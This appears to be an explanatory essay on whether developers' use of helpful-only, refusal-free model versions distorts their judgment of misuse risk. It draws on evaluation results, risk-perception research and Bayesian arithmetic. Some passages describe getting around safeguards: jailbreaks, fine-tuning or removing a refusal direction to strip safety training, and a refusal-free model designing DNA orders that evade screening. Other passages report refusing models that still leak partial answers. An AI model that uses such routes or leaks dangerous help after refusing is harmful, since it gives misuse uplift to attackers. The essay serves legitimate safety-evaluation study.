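# Do helpful-only models distort AI developers' perception of risk?

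## What helpful-only models are and what "distortion" would mean

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these versions mainly to find out how much harm a new model could do if misused. They use them in-house and give selected outside testers access. The public versions refuse many harmful requests and usually have automatic filters as well. Some of the people who judge whether a model is safe to release have therefore seen it do things that hardly anyone else will see. That experience might give them a more accurate view of the risk than outsiders have, or it might skew their view. The difference matters because their judgment also shapes the tests on which release decisions are based.

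### Four versions of one model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a document in almost any style, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse them. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

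Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. A public model is trained to carry out requests and also gets safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful ones, while a helpful-only model is trained to carry out requests without safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists a helpful-only version among those that exist during training. OpenAI sometimes calls its helpful-only models "railfree".

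A helpful-only model can be an earlier stage of the released model, after it has learned to help and before it has learned to refuse. But a developer may also train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. In that case no earlier, unrestricted version exists, and the company has to build a separate helpful-only model for testing. That model may differ from the product in more than its willingness to answer.

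The next kind of model is safety-trained but runs without classifiers. A classifier is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks or reroutes anything dangerous. Switching it off doesn't change the model's training, so the model can still refuse. Anthropic made this distinction when it described several incidents in its cybersecurity tests in 2026. It said the models involved ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but had kept their safety training and were not helpful-only.

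The public product has all of it: safety training, classifiers, monitoring and limits on who may use what. Together these are the safeguards.

Writers and companies often blur the distinctions between these versions. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic applies the phrase "no safeguards" to Mythos 5.1, the version it offers to vetted organisations, and describes the helpful-only version in much the same way. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. Bowen and colleagues found similarly loose wording elsewhere. Anthropic had earlier described a model as "low-refusal" without saying how often it refused, and Meta had reported tests of its Llama model "without guardrails" in which the model still refused requests. Readers who see "unrestricted" in a headline or company report should ask which restrictions were off.

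"Developers" and "the public" are convenient labels for two ends of a range, since some people outside a company use less restricted models than some of its employees do. The outside experts who tried to plan biological and chemical attacks with Mythos 5.1, as part of Anthropic's testing, mostly worked with a helpful-only version. An Anthropic engineer who uses Claude to write code may never use one. Models without classifiers have reached more outsiders. In May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers, and a misapplied internal setting let about 50,000 outside contractors use its models with the bioweapon filters off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

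### Why developers make them

A test can't measure a model's ability to answer a question if the model refuses. For example, if a model refuses to say how to fix a failed virology experiment, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have given a correct answer.

The gap can be large enough to change a test's conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten laboratory know-how that someone making a biological weapon would need. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, taken from expert answers, as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, above the warning line. The increase from 38 right answers to 54 came from about sixteen questions that the model would not fully answer.

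Evaluators can deal with refusals in a few ways. OpenAI's method of counting them as successes gives an upper bound on the model's score, which is cautious but uninformative when the model refuses a lot. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, left refused questions out of some of its scores. Doing the same on the 60-question test would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. This assumes the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered, but models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may also be the hardest.

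The third way is to test a model that does not refuse. OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version for abilities near its highest danger level, many of which it has trained its models to refuse to use. Refusals were lowering Mythos 5.1's scores on several of Anthropic's biology tests, so Anthropic took those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, which still refused occasionally.

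Testing a helpful-only model can also give developers reason to worry less. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused, which left unclear whether it was capable of running one. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of what such a campaign would need.

Using a helpful-only model removes only one reason for underestimating what a model can do, though. Testers still have to draw out its best work with good prompts, tools and enough time, which is called elicitation. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for this reason.

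### Unrestricted is not the same as stronger

Staff at AI companies also use new models before anyone else does, which gives them a second kind of privileged view that is often confused with the first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that the leading companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

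Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a "Model 2" that the company intends to keep for internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, quotes a more mixed comparison from the same report, in which Model 2 is better in some areas, worse in others, and slightly ahead overall. These accounts distinguish Model 2 by its capability and restricted circulation, neither of which makes a model helpful-only.

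A person can have either kind of exposure without the other. A tester with the helpful-only version of a year-old model sees what safeguards normally hold back, but in a model less capable than those the public can already use. That teaches the tester something about how much the safeguards prevent. A researcher with a safety-trained copy of an unreleased model sees new abilities with the usual safeguards in place, and learns something about where the technology is going. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, had both kinds at once when OpenAI gave him an early, unrestricted GPT-4 months before its release in 2023. When someone comes away from an experience like that more worried, it is hard to tell whether the missing safeguards or the new abilities caused the worry.

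### Do public models reveal the same capabilities?

One reply to all this is that developers have no special view, because the models on sale already show essentially the same capabilities. That reply contains three different claims:

1. The underlying model is the same.
2. A determined user can reach the same abilities.
3. The public is only months behind.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A helpful-only model is only roughly the same as the version it is compared with, because different training has given it different parameters. Even when two versions share exactly the same model, users may not get the same information from them, because a filter can block an answer the model could have given.

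The claim about determined users depends on how well safeguards hold. Users get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to slip past a model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues describe another route, through services that let customers train a company's model further on their own data. How well these methods work varies by model and by month. Anthropic is most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most questions in a whole field. In September 2026 it reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. The effort required also matters. An ability that a skilled attacker can extract after two weeks of work is within reach in one sense, but the millions of people who never try do not see it, so it does not inform their beliefs.

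The claim about months applies only to developers' exposure to stronger models, not to unrestricted ones. When a model reaches the public after six weeks, people outside the company can use a model of the same strength, but its safeguards are on, so it still refuses requests that an unrestricted version would fulfill. If a model is never released, the public catches up in strength when another equally strong model goes on sale.

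A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Each needs its own evidence, since a successful jailbreak, for example, is not evidence about release delays.

### When a belief counts as distorted

Distortion here means that a developer believes a model is more or less dangerous than the evidence supports.

A difference of opinion between developers and outsiders is not in itself distortion, because someone who has seen more evidence should reach a different estimate. If staff at a company estimate a model's danger at twice what the public does, the staff may be exaggerating, the public may be missing something, or both may be wrong. To call either view distorted, one must compare it with what all the available evidence would support.

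Whether a belief about risk is distorted also depends on which risk it is about. Suppose a helpful-only model correctly answers nine in ten questions about some dangerous procedure, while skilled attackers can get the same answers out of the public product one time in a hundred. A developer who judges the danger by the nine-in-ten figure has a fair idea of what a thief could get from a stolen copy, but greatly overestimates what attackers could get from the released product. An outsider who has tried the product and relies on the one-in-a-hundred figure is about right about the risk from release and far too low on the risk from theft.

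For a **public release**, the relevant risk is that of the product with its safeguards on, including when users try to defeat them. Results from the helpful-only model show what harm the model could do if the safeguards fail, but not how often they will fail. If a company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), the distinction between the two versions mostly disappears, since users can train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a dangerous result before safeguards rules out an open-weight release but may still allow access through a monitored service, and that testing the model only with safeguards or only without them gives a misleading picture.

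Someone who steals a model doesn't get the company's classifiers, which run separately, and can try to strip out the model's safety training. The helpful-only version is therefore close to what a thief could end up with. A thief might also steal the helpful-only version itself, and Bowen and colleagues warn that companies add to this danger by keeping unrestricted copies for research. The likelihood of theft depends on the company's security, which developers can't judge by using the model. On security, thezvi objects that Anthropic's precautions leave attacks by nation states out of scope.

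When a company uses a model internally, its staff may have a stronger version than the public, with looser limits. Harm may come from the model taking actions nobody authorised, as well as from people with bad intentions. How a model responds when asked to cause harm is a poor guide to what it will do unasked. OpenAI judges the risk of internal use separately from the risk of release. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI responded by encrypting copies of the model, tightening access and monitoring its own staff's use.

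No published study appears to have directly measured how working with a helpful-only model changes a developer's beliefs about any of these risks, so arguments on either side have to rely on indirect evidence.

Those who think helpful-only models distort judgment argue that a tester who spends weeks with a model that answers everything sees its abilities vividly, but never sees the refusals, filters, account suspensions or practical difficulties that could keep an answer from leading to a catastrophe. On this view, testers who come to fear the unrestricted model also come to fear the product, and those who have seen the model do something frightening build their tests around that. Some would add that familiarity can have the opposite effect, because a person who reads alarming answers every day and never sees anything come of them may stop finding them alarming.

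Those who disagree say that safeguards hide what a model can do. A helpful-only model shows what the developer has actually built, so the people with the distorted picture are those outside the companies, who judge by the public version. Others reject the charge of distortion because they think public models already reveal essentially the same capabilities, so exposure to helpful-only models gives developers little that outsiders lack. These two replies often appear together, but they are hard to reconcile, because if public models reveal everything important, working with a helpful-only model cannot give developers a much truer picture than everyone else has.

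## Theory: how exposure could raise or lower a researcher's estimate of risk

Psychologists and sociologists have found that closeness to a danger can raise people's estimates of it, through vivid examples and dread, or lower them, through familiarity and a long run without accidents. None of the studies below involved AI developers, so each applies only to the extent that the people and dangers studied resemble AI developers and the risks they assess.

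### Vivid examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but the estimate goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because words that start with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

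Testers of a helpful-only model collect memorable examples of dangerous answers, but they probably don't see people try to use those answers and fail. A tester who judges the chance of a disaster by what comes to mind will overestimate it. People seem to make this kind of mistake about everyday dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought murder was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. One likely reason is that people talk about murders more.

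These experiments differ from the AI case because letters and causes of death can be counted, whereas a catastrophe caused with a model's help would be closer to a one-off event. Tversky and Kahneman thought availability would affect judgments of one-off events too. People would imagine a story that leads to the event, and think the event likely if the story came easily. Dwelling on an outcome would make it seem more probable, and one compelling story would make it harder to think of others. Testers do much the same when they imagine how a model could help cause a catastrophe. But Tversky and Kahneman's experiments all had answers that could be checked, and they were speculating about one-off events from everyday examples, such as a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely.

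Availability can also make an estimate too low. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study in which flood-plain managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Similarly, an outsider who has only seen a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may underestimate the risk because they find it hard to picture the same model doing damage.

### Dread

From 1978 onwards, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power on qualities such as how new, controllable and dreadful they seemed. People tended to give higher risk ratings to hazards they dreaded, roughly those that seemed catastrophic and beyond their control. Help with a biological weapon would presumably score high on dread, so a tester who watches a model offer it might overestimate the risk.

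In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, Sjöberg (1992) argued that researchers had greatly overstated the importance of these qualities. The early studies used small, unrepresentative samples. They also averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns, which shows little about how any one person thinks. When later researchers surveyed the general population and analysed individual answers, the same qualities explained much less.

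Sjöberg's own data suggest that dread may affect how much people want a risk reduced rather than how large they think it is. He asked 157 people to rate 43 risks. Across the risks, the perceived size of a risk correlated almost perfectly with its perceived probability (0.97). How much people wanted a risk reduced correlated strongly with how bad the consequences would be (0.81) and hardly at all with probability (0.09). These figures also come from averages, which Sjöberg criticised others for using, so they are only suggestive.

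If AI developers think in the same way, a tester might demand much stronger safeguards after using a helpful-only model without thinking a disaster is any more likely. The tester may just have a clearer idea of how bad one would be. It would then be a mistake to infer developers' probability estimates from the precautions they ask for.

### Familiarity and near misses

Repeated experience without an accident can lower a researcher's estimate of risk. In laboratory gambles, people who learn the odds by playing repeatedly tend to give a small chance of a big loss too little weight, while people who read the odds tend to give it too much. This is partly because those who learn by playing play too few rounds. Someone who takes a 1 in 20 chance of a loss ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the loss.

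Managers may misread near misses, which are events where only luck prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks (abstract in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

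When a tester asks a helpful-only model a dangerous question in an ordinary test, no harm follows because the tester doesn't intend any. The test isn't a near miss, since harm wasn't avoided by luck. It is also no evidence about what would happen if the answer reached someone who did mean harm, although after a few hundred such tests a researcher may find it difficult not to feel reassured. The eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors used models with the bioweapon filters off are closer to a near miss, because the company had not intended to give them that access.

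After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a slower version of the same problem at NASA. She called it the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation.

On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, though the design did not allow for any erosion. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to accept it. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, they were convinced that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they began to look normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle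 could fly with the flaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) traced a similar history behind the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, which had been struck by a piece of insulating foam.

Vaughan attributes normalization mainly to the organisation. NASA had a schedule to keep, and those responsible for oversight depended on the project engineers for information. AI companies also have release dates, and their senior managers can't repeat every test themselves. But getting used to a helpful-only model's answers is not normalization in Vaughan's sense, because the model is supposed to answer, whereas the O-rings were not supposed to erode. A better parallel would be a company that set a warning threshold for a test, watched one model after another cross it, and came to treat this as routine because no harm had followed.

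Not everyone close to the shuttle became complacent, either. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were far closer.

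Hands-on knowledge doesn't explain all of the differences, however. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for the engines alone, while NASA engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. AI developers' in-house testers know the model first-hand, as the shuttle's working engineers knew their hardware, but they also work for the company that makes it, as Rocketdyne's engineers did.

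### What workers in hazardous industries believe

Surveys of nuclear workers seem to support the idea that familiarity makes people less worried. The 428 plant employees surveyed for *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* thought a serious accident was less likely than the general public did. *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (Perko, Adam and Stassen, 2015) compared members of the Belgian public with new and experienced nuclear employees, and found that people with more experience of radiation saw less risk in it.

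It is hard to tell from such surveys whether the work changed people's minds or attracted people who were already calm. Perko and colleagues found that new employees, like experienced ones, saw more risk in medical X-rays than in a nuclear accident, though they had had little time to learn this on the job. Members of the public without experience of radiation saw more risk in a nuclear accident. Sjöberg reports that Swedish students aged 18 and 19 on science and technology courses worried much less about nuclear technology than other students, before any had become experts.

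People may also leave when they are worried. In the survey of 428 plant employees, those who thought an accident more likely were less committed to their employer. *Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management*, another analysis of 428 nuclear workers, found that those with more confidence in top management thought the plant safer.

At AI companies this sorting could work in either direction. Sjöberg distinguishes protectors, experts who see their role as warning people, from promoters, who worry more about the harm done by excessive caution. A company's misuse testers may well include more protectors than its sales department does. If the testers are more worried than their colleagues, their use of a helpful-only model may explain little of the difference. To measure the model's effect, a company would need to ask staff for their risk estimates before and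 after they first used it, and preferably choose at random who got access first.

Other surveys make it hard to claim that exposure has a single effect. *Radiation risk perception* (2014) compared 332 experts who were regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 lay people. The experts were less worried about nuclear waste and accidents, but more worried about X-rays and natural radiation. *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry* surveyed 622 platform workers and found that their relative feelings of safety about major hazards, such as explosions, agreed with engineers' calculations. *Professional culture and risk perception* (2007), a study of Norwegian fishermen and offshore vessel crews, concluded that workers' sense of danger need not agree with calculated risk and may reflect the conventions of their workplace.

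Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately, partly because the groups also differed in social and demographic ways that affect such judgments.

These surveys may also apply less well to AI because plant and platform workers are partly judging a danger to themselves. Sjöberg found that people rate risks to themselves far lower than the same risks to others. An AI tester is mostly judging what strangers might do to other strangers, so some of the calm in the nuclear surveys may not appear at AI companies.

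### How much one answer should change a belief

Exposure could push estimates in either direction, so researchers need a way to work out how far their estimates should move. Tversky and Kahneman mention studies in which people judged the link between a symptom and a disease by how often the two occurred together, and largely ignored cases where one was absent. A tester can make a similar mistake by treating a fluent answer about a dangerous task as a sign that the model can explain the task correctly, while ignoring the many models that answer fluently but can't.

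Bayes' rule takes both cases into account. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

In an example with invented numbers, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can give working instructions for some dangerous task. The tester asks the helpful-only version and gets a fluent, confident, compliant answer. If such an answer appears 90% of the time when the model can help and 60% of the time when it can't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

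Now suppose another tester reads the same answer and treats it as nine times as likely to come from a capable model as from an incapable one. That would be right if incapable models produced such answers only 10% of the time. The tester's new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%. This tester has mistaken compliance for competence. A model trained to comply will usually produce an answer that reads well, whether or not it would work.

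Reading more answers doesn't necessarily make a tester's estimate more accurate. If ten fluent answers were independent pieces of evidence, even the cautious tester should be about 94% sure. But a model that can give one convincing wrong answer can probably give ten, so the answers are not independent. A tester who treats them as independent could become too confident after weeks of exposure.

A tester's estimate also depends on where it starts. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people read short descriptions of individuals and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants knew that most of the people in the pool were engineers, and others knew that most were lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds should have differed by a factor of 5.44, but their answers were essentially the same. If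 a tester forgot the initial 20% and started from even odds, the fluent answer would raise the estimate to 60%.

The 20% starting point may be too low for a model that already does well on hard biology tests. Someone who thinks models seldom bluff about technical matters might also replace the 60% with 30%, which would raise the result to about 43%. Experts could measure how often models bluff by checking their answers.

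The helpful-only model is also most useful when its answers are checked this way. Suppose an expert examines the fluent answer, and would approve 80% of such answers from models that can help and 10% of those from models that can't. The cautious tester's estimate should rise from 27% to 75% if the expert approves, and fall to about 8% if the expert finds that the instructions would fail. A user of the public version who gets only a refusal has nothing to check, and should stay at 20% if the model would refuse whether or not it could help. So exposure can give a tester a much better estimate than an outsider has, but mostly because the tester can have the model's answers checked.

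### From a capable model to expected harm

Knowing what a model can do is still not the same as knowing how much harm to expect from it. A simple formula separates the parts:

expected harm = attempts × share that get help × added chance of success

The last term, the uplift, is how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success. The formula gives the number of extra successful attacks, so to estimate harm one would still have to multiply by the damage each attack does.

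Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 100 times a year, and the model's help raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. (This figure is also invented, and trials with human participants are a better guide to real uplift.) If every attempt gets help, the model adds 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If safeguards stop 90% of the attempts from getting help, it adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years.

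A tester who has used only the helpful-only version could correctly estimate how much its help raises an attacker's chance of success, yet overestimate the danger of the released product tenfold by forgetting that an attacker may not get the same help from it. The tester also can't learn from using the model how many people will attempt an attack.

The three terms may also affect one another. People who get past the safeguards are likely to be more skilled than the rest, so they might make better use of the help or have needed it less. Reducing the number of people who get help by 90% therefore might not reduce harm by exactly 90%.

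On the same figures, a year with no extra successes is weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of such a year is about 82% if the true rate is 0.2 extra successes a year, and about 98% if it is 0.02. Someone who began the year thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one about a 46% chance at the end. A staff member who became sure after that year that the danger had been exaggerated would be reasoning as NASA did when it treated earlier successful flights as evidence that the shuttle's O-rings were safe.

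If someone steals the model, a person who relies on the product's figure of 0.02 would underestimate the risk, because without the company's safeguards the share that gets help could go back up to 100%. With the same number of attempts, the expected number of extra successes would again be 0.2 a year, ten times the product's figure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such attackers already have the model when the year begins. The expected number of extra successes is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.029, about a third of which comes from theft.

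## Tests of the same model with and without safeguards

In the formula for expected harm, the share of attempts that get help depends on a product's safeguards. Testers can estimate how much the safeguards matter by giving the same test to a model with and without them. Comparing the scores also helps check the claim that public models already reveal essentially the same capabilities as unrestricted ones. The larger the gap between the scores, the more of the model's capabilities are visible to developers who use the unrestricted version but not to people who judge by the public one.

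Clean pairs are scarce. Companies often publish a score for only one version, and some comparisons change more than the safeguards.

### Why refusal can change while knowledge stays

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Safety training uses far less text and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. The model still needs most of the underlying facts, because the chemistry that would help someone make a poison also helps a student with homework, and dangerous questions are hard to recognise without some knowledge of the subject.

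OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a model before and after post-training. OpenAI gave multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the finished model, which had been trained to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Averaged over the exams, the base model scored 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. The exams gave the finished model no reason to refuse, and a base model is different from a helpful-only one. But if post-training had overwritten much of what GPT-4 knew, the finished model should have scored lower than the base model.

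Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity, which differs between harmful and harmless requests. Without that pattern, the model mostly complies with harmful requests, and its answers to harmless ones hardly change. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding. It also cites research in which further training on harmless material unintentionally made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

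Bowen and colleagues tested more directly whether refusals are separate from capability, using Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. When they trained these models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply and accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. The separation is not perfect, since training a model to comply can have side effects, but it is good enough that a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the capability to answer.

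### Estimating hidden knowledge from a public model

Outsiders can rarely run the helpful-only version of a company's model, but they may not need it to measure the model's knowledge. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI took about 400 chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark. The questions test knowledge that would be useful for developing a weapon, but each is harmless enough by itself that public models almost never refuse to answer it. A public model's score is therefore a lower bound on its helpful-only version's score.

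The researchers then measured how often the same models helped when the danger was obvious. An AI model rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone making a chemical weapon might ask. The researchers kept the 39 requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on the harmless questions | Compliance with the dangerous requests |
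|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

By this measure, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same amount of chemistry knowledge. Someone who put dangerous requests to both would have got help from GPT-4o half the time and from o1 about one time in eight, and might have concluded that o1 had less knowledge. If they had tested only unrestricted versions, they would have wrongly treated the two products as equally risky.

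How much these results should worry a company depends on what level of accuracy it considers too dangerous. Bowen and colleagues consider two thresholds. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, while o1 refused often enough that it might be safe to offer as a monitored service. If anything up to 80% is tolerable, all four models could be released, and GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning about its more capable successors.

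The study gives some support to the view that developers have no private knowledge, because outsiders with ordinary access and no jailbreak measured something that a helpful-only model would have shown them. But this method works only for abilities that testers can break into harmless questions. Choosing the right answer from four is also much easier than writing instructions that work, and guessing alone scores about 25%. The compliance figures are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers.

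### The gap grows with model size

With an open-weight model, researchers can remove the safeguards themselves and run both versions. The same four researchers did this for *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They tested Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, using this measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between a model's score on this measure with its safeguards removed and its score with them intact. The researchers measured accuracy using the WMDP questions, this time on biology and hacking as well as chemistry. To keep refusals from lowering accuracy, they recorded which answer the model rated most probable, even if it would have refused to reply. To measure compliance, they used an AI model to generate 1,111 openly harmful questions, and they did not publish answers to them.

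They found that the gap widens as models get larger, probably because larger models answer more accurately once the safeguards are removed, even if the safeguards refuse the same share of requests in both. In an invented example, removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in a small model with 30% accuracy and a large one with 75%. The gap is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for the small model and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 for the large one.

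If this holds for later models, developers and ordinary users will form increasingly different impressions of the same model as models improve, even if the safeguards never become stricter. Experience with a weak helpful-only model could also leave a developer too relaxed about a strong one.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a limited proxy. A direct test would ask the model realistic, dangerous questions and have experts check the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on the harmful requests as on the harmless questions, which nobody checked. The measure also gives some credit for guessing, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

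For open-weight models, these experiments largely confirm the claim about determined users. Anyone with the parameters and some technical skill can get what the developer's helpful-only version would provide.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

The models in those studies are now old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a more recent one, the flagship model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio tested the launch candidate and a railfree, or helpful-only, version, both from the same saved copy of the model. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so any refusals by the launch candidate came from its training. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of safety training.

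Four of the tests measure knowledge of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, common methods in molecular biology, work with especially worrying human pathogens, and specialist topics that only a handful of people in the world know. SecureBio gives the launch candidate's scores on three of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the better of the two versions' scores on each and does not identify which version achieved it. The other tests require the model to carry out tasks with software tools.

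| Test | Launch candidate | Railfree version | Best score of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | about 54% | – | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | about 60% | – | 60.0% |
| World-Class Bio | about 68% | – | 68.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | – | – | 68.4% |
| ReproBAIT (rebuilding a published biology AI tool from its paper) | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| ABLE (protein design) | best of any model on the steps it attempted; refused the highest-level planning | – | – |
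| Evading DNA screening | refused | highest of any model tested | – |

On the first three tests, the launch candidate's scores match the best scores of either version after rounding, so the railfree version was better by less than a point, if at all. The three-point difference on ReproBAIT is small enough that it may be due to chance. On all of these tests, a developer using the railfree version would have learned almost nothing that a tester could not learn from the launch candidate.

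The DNA screening test came out very differently. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, and in the test, a model must design an order that gets past the check. The launch candidate refused outright, as did other leading models with their safeguards on, so asking it directly could not have shown whether it was able to do the task. The railfree version set a record and reliably found a way past one commercial screening program.

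The result is less alarming than it sounds because, as SecureBio notes, the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use. A tester who remembers only that the model beat the screening could overestimate the danger, while one who saw only the refusal would have no estimate of it.

SecureBio's experts also had open-ended conversations with the railfree version. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that its judgment was limited, so people still had to supply some of their own. Removing a model's refusals does not fix other weaknesses such as limited judgment.

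### Refusals that give part of the answer

A refusal doesn't always keep the answer from the user. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, also with the content filters off. The model partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at the DNA screening task, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. Every attempt at one protein-design planning task contained a refusal, but the model then offered to help with a supposedly safer alternative and researched a plan that still met many of the original criteria.

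If testers count every refusal as a zero, or leave refused attempts out as SecureBio did for one set of its scores, they miss any help the model gave after refusing. The difference between a refusing model and a helpful-only one can therefore be smaller than the refusal rate suggests.

What outsiders see also depends heavily on which model they use. On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, although those questions may have been easier. Someone who used only Opus 4 would have had little idea how well it could answer questions about these pathogens.

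Published charts can create the same impression. On OpenAI's 60-question test of laboratory know-how, which has a warning line at 80%, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that GPT-5.4 looks weak on its chart because the plotted score counts refusals as wrong. A reader who missed the explanation would think the model was well below the line.

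After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested how the product's safeguards handled 542 biology prompts, some benign and some high-risk ones that experts thought a model should refuse. Sol answered 99% of the benign prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. About a third of the high-risk prompts got past the safeguards, so a developer would be wrong to assume that the public sees only refusals. The test didn't measure how useful the answers were, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker gets a third of what the railfree version offers.

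### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

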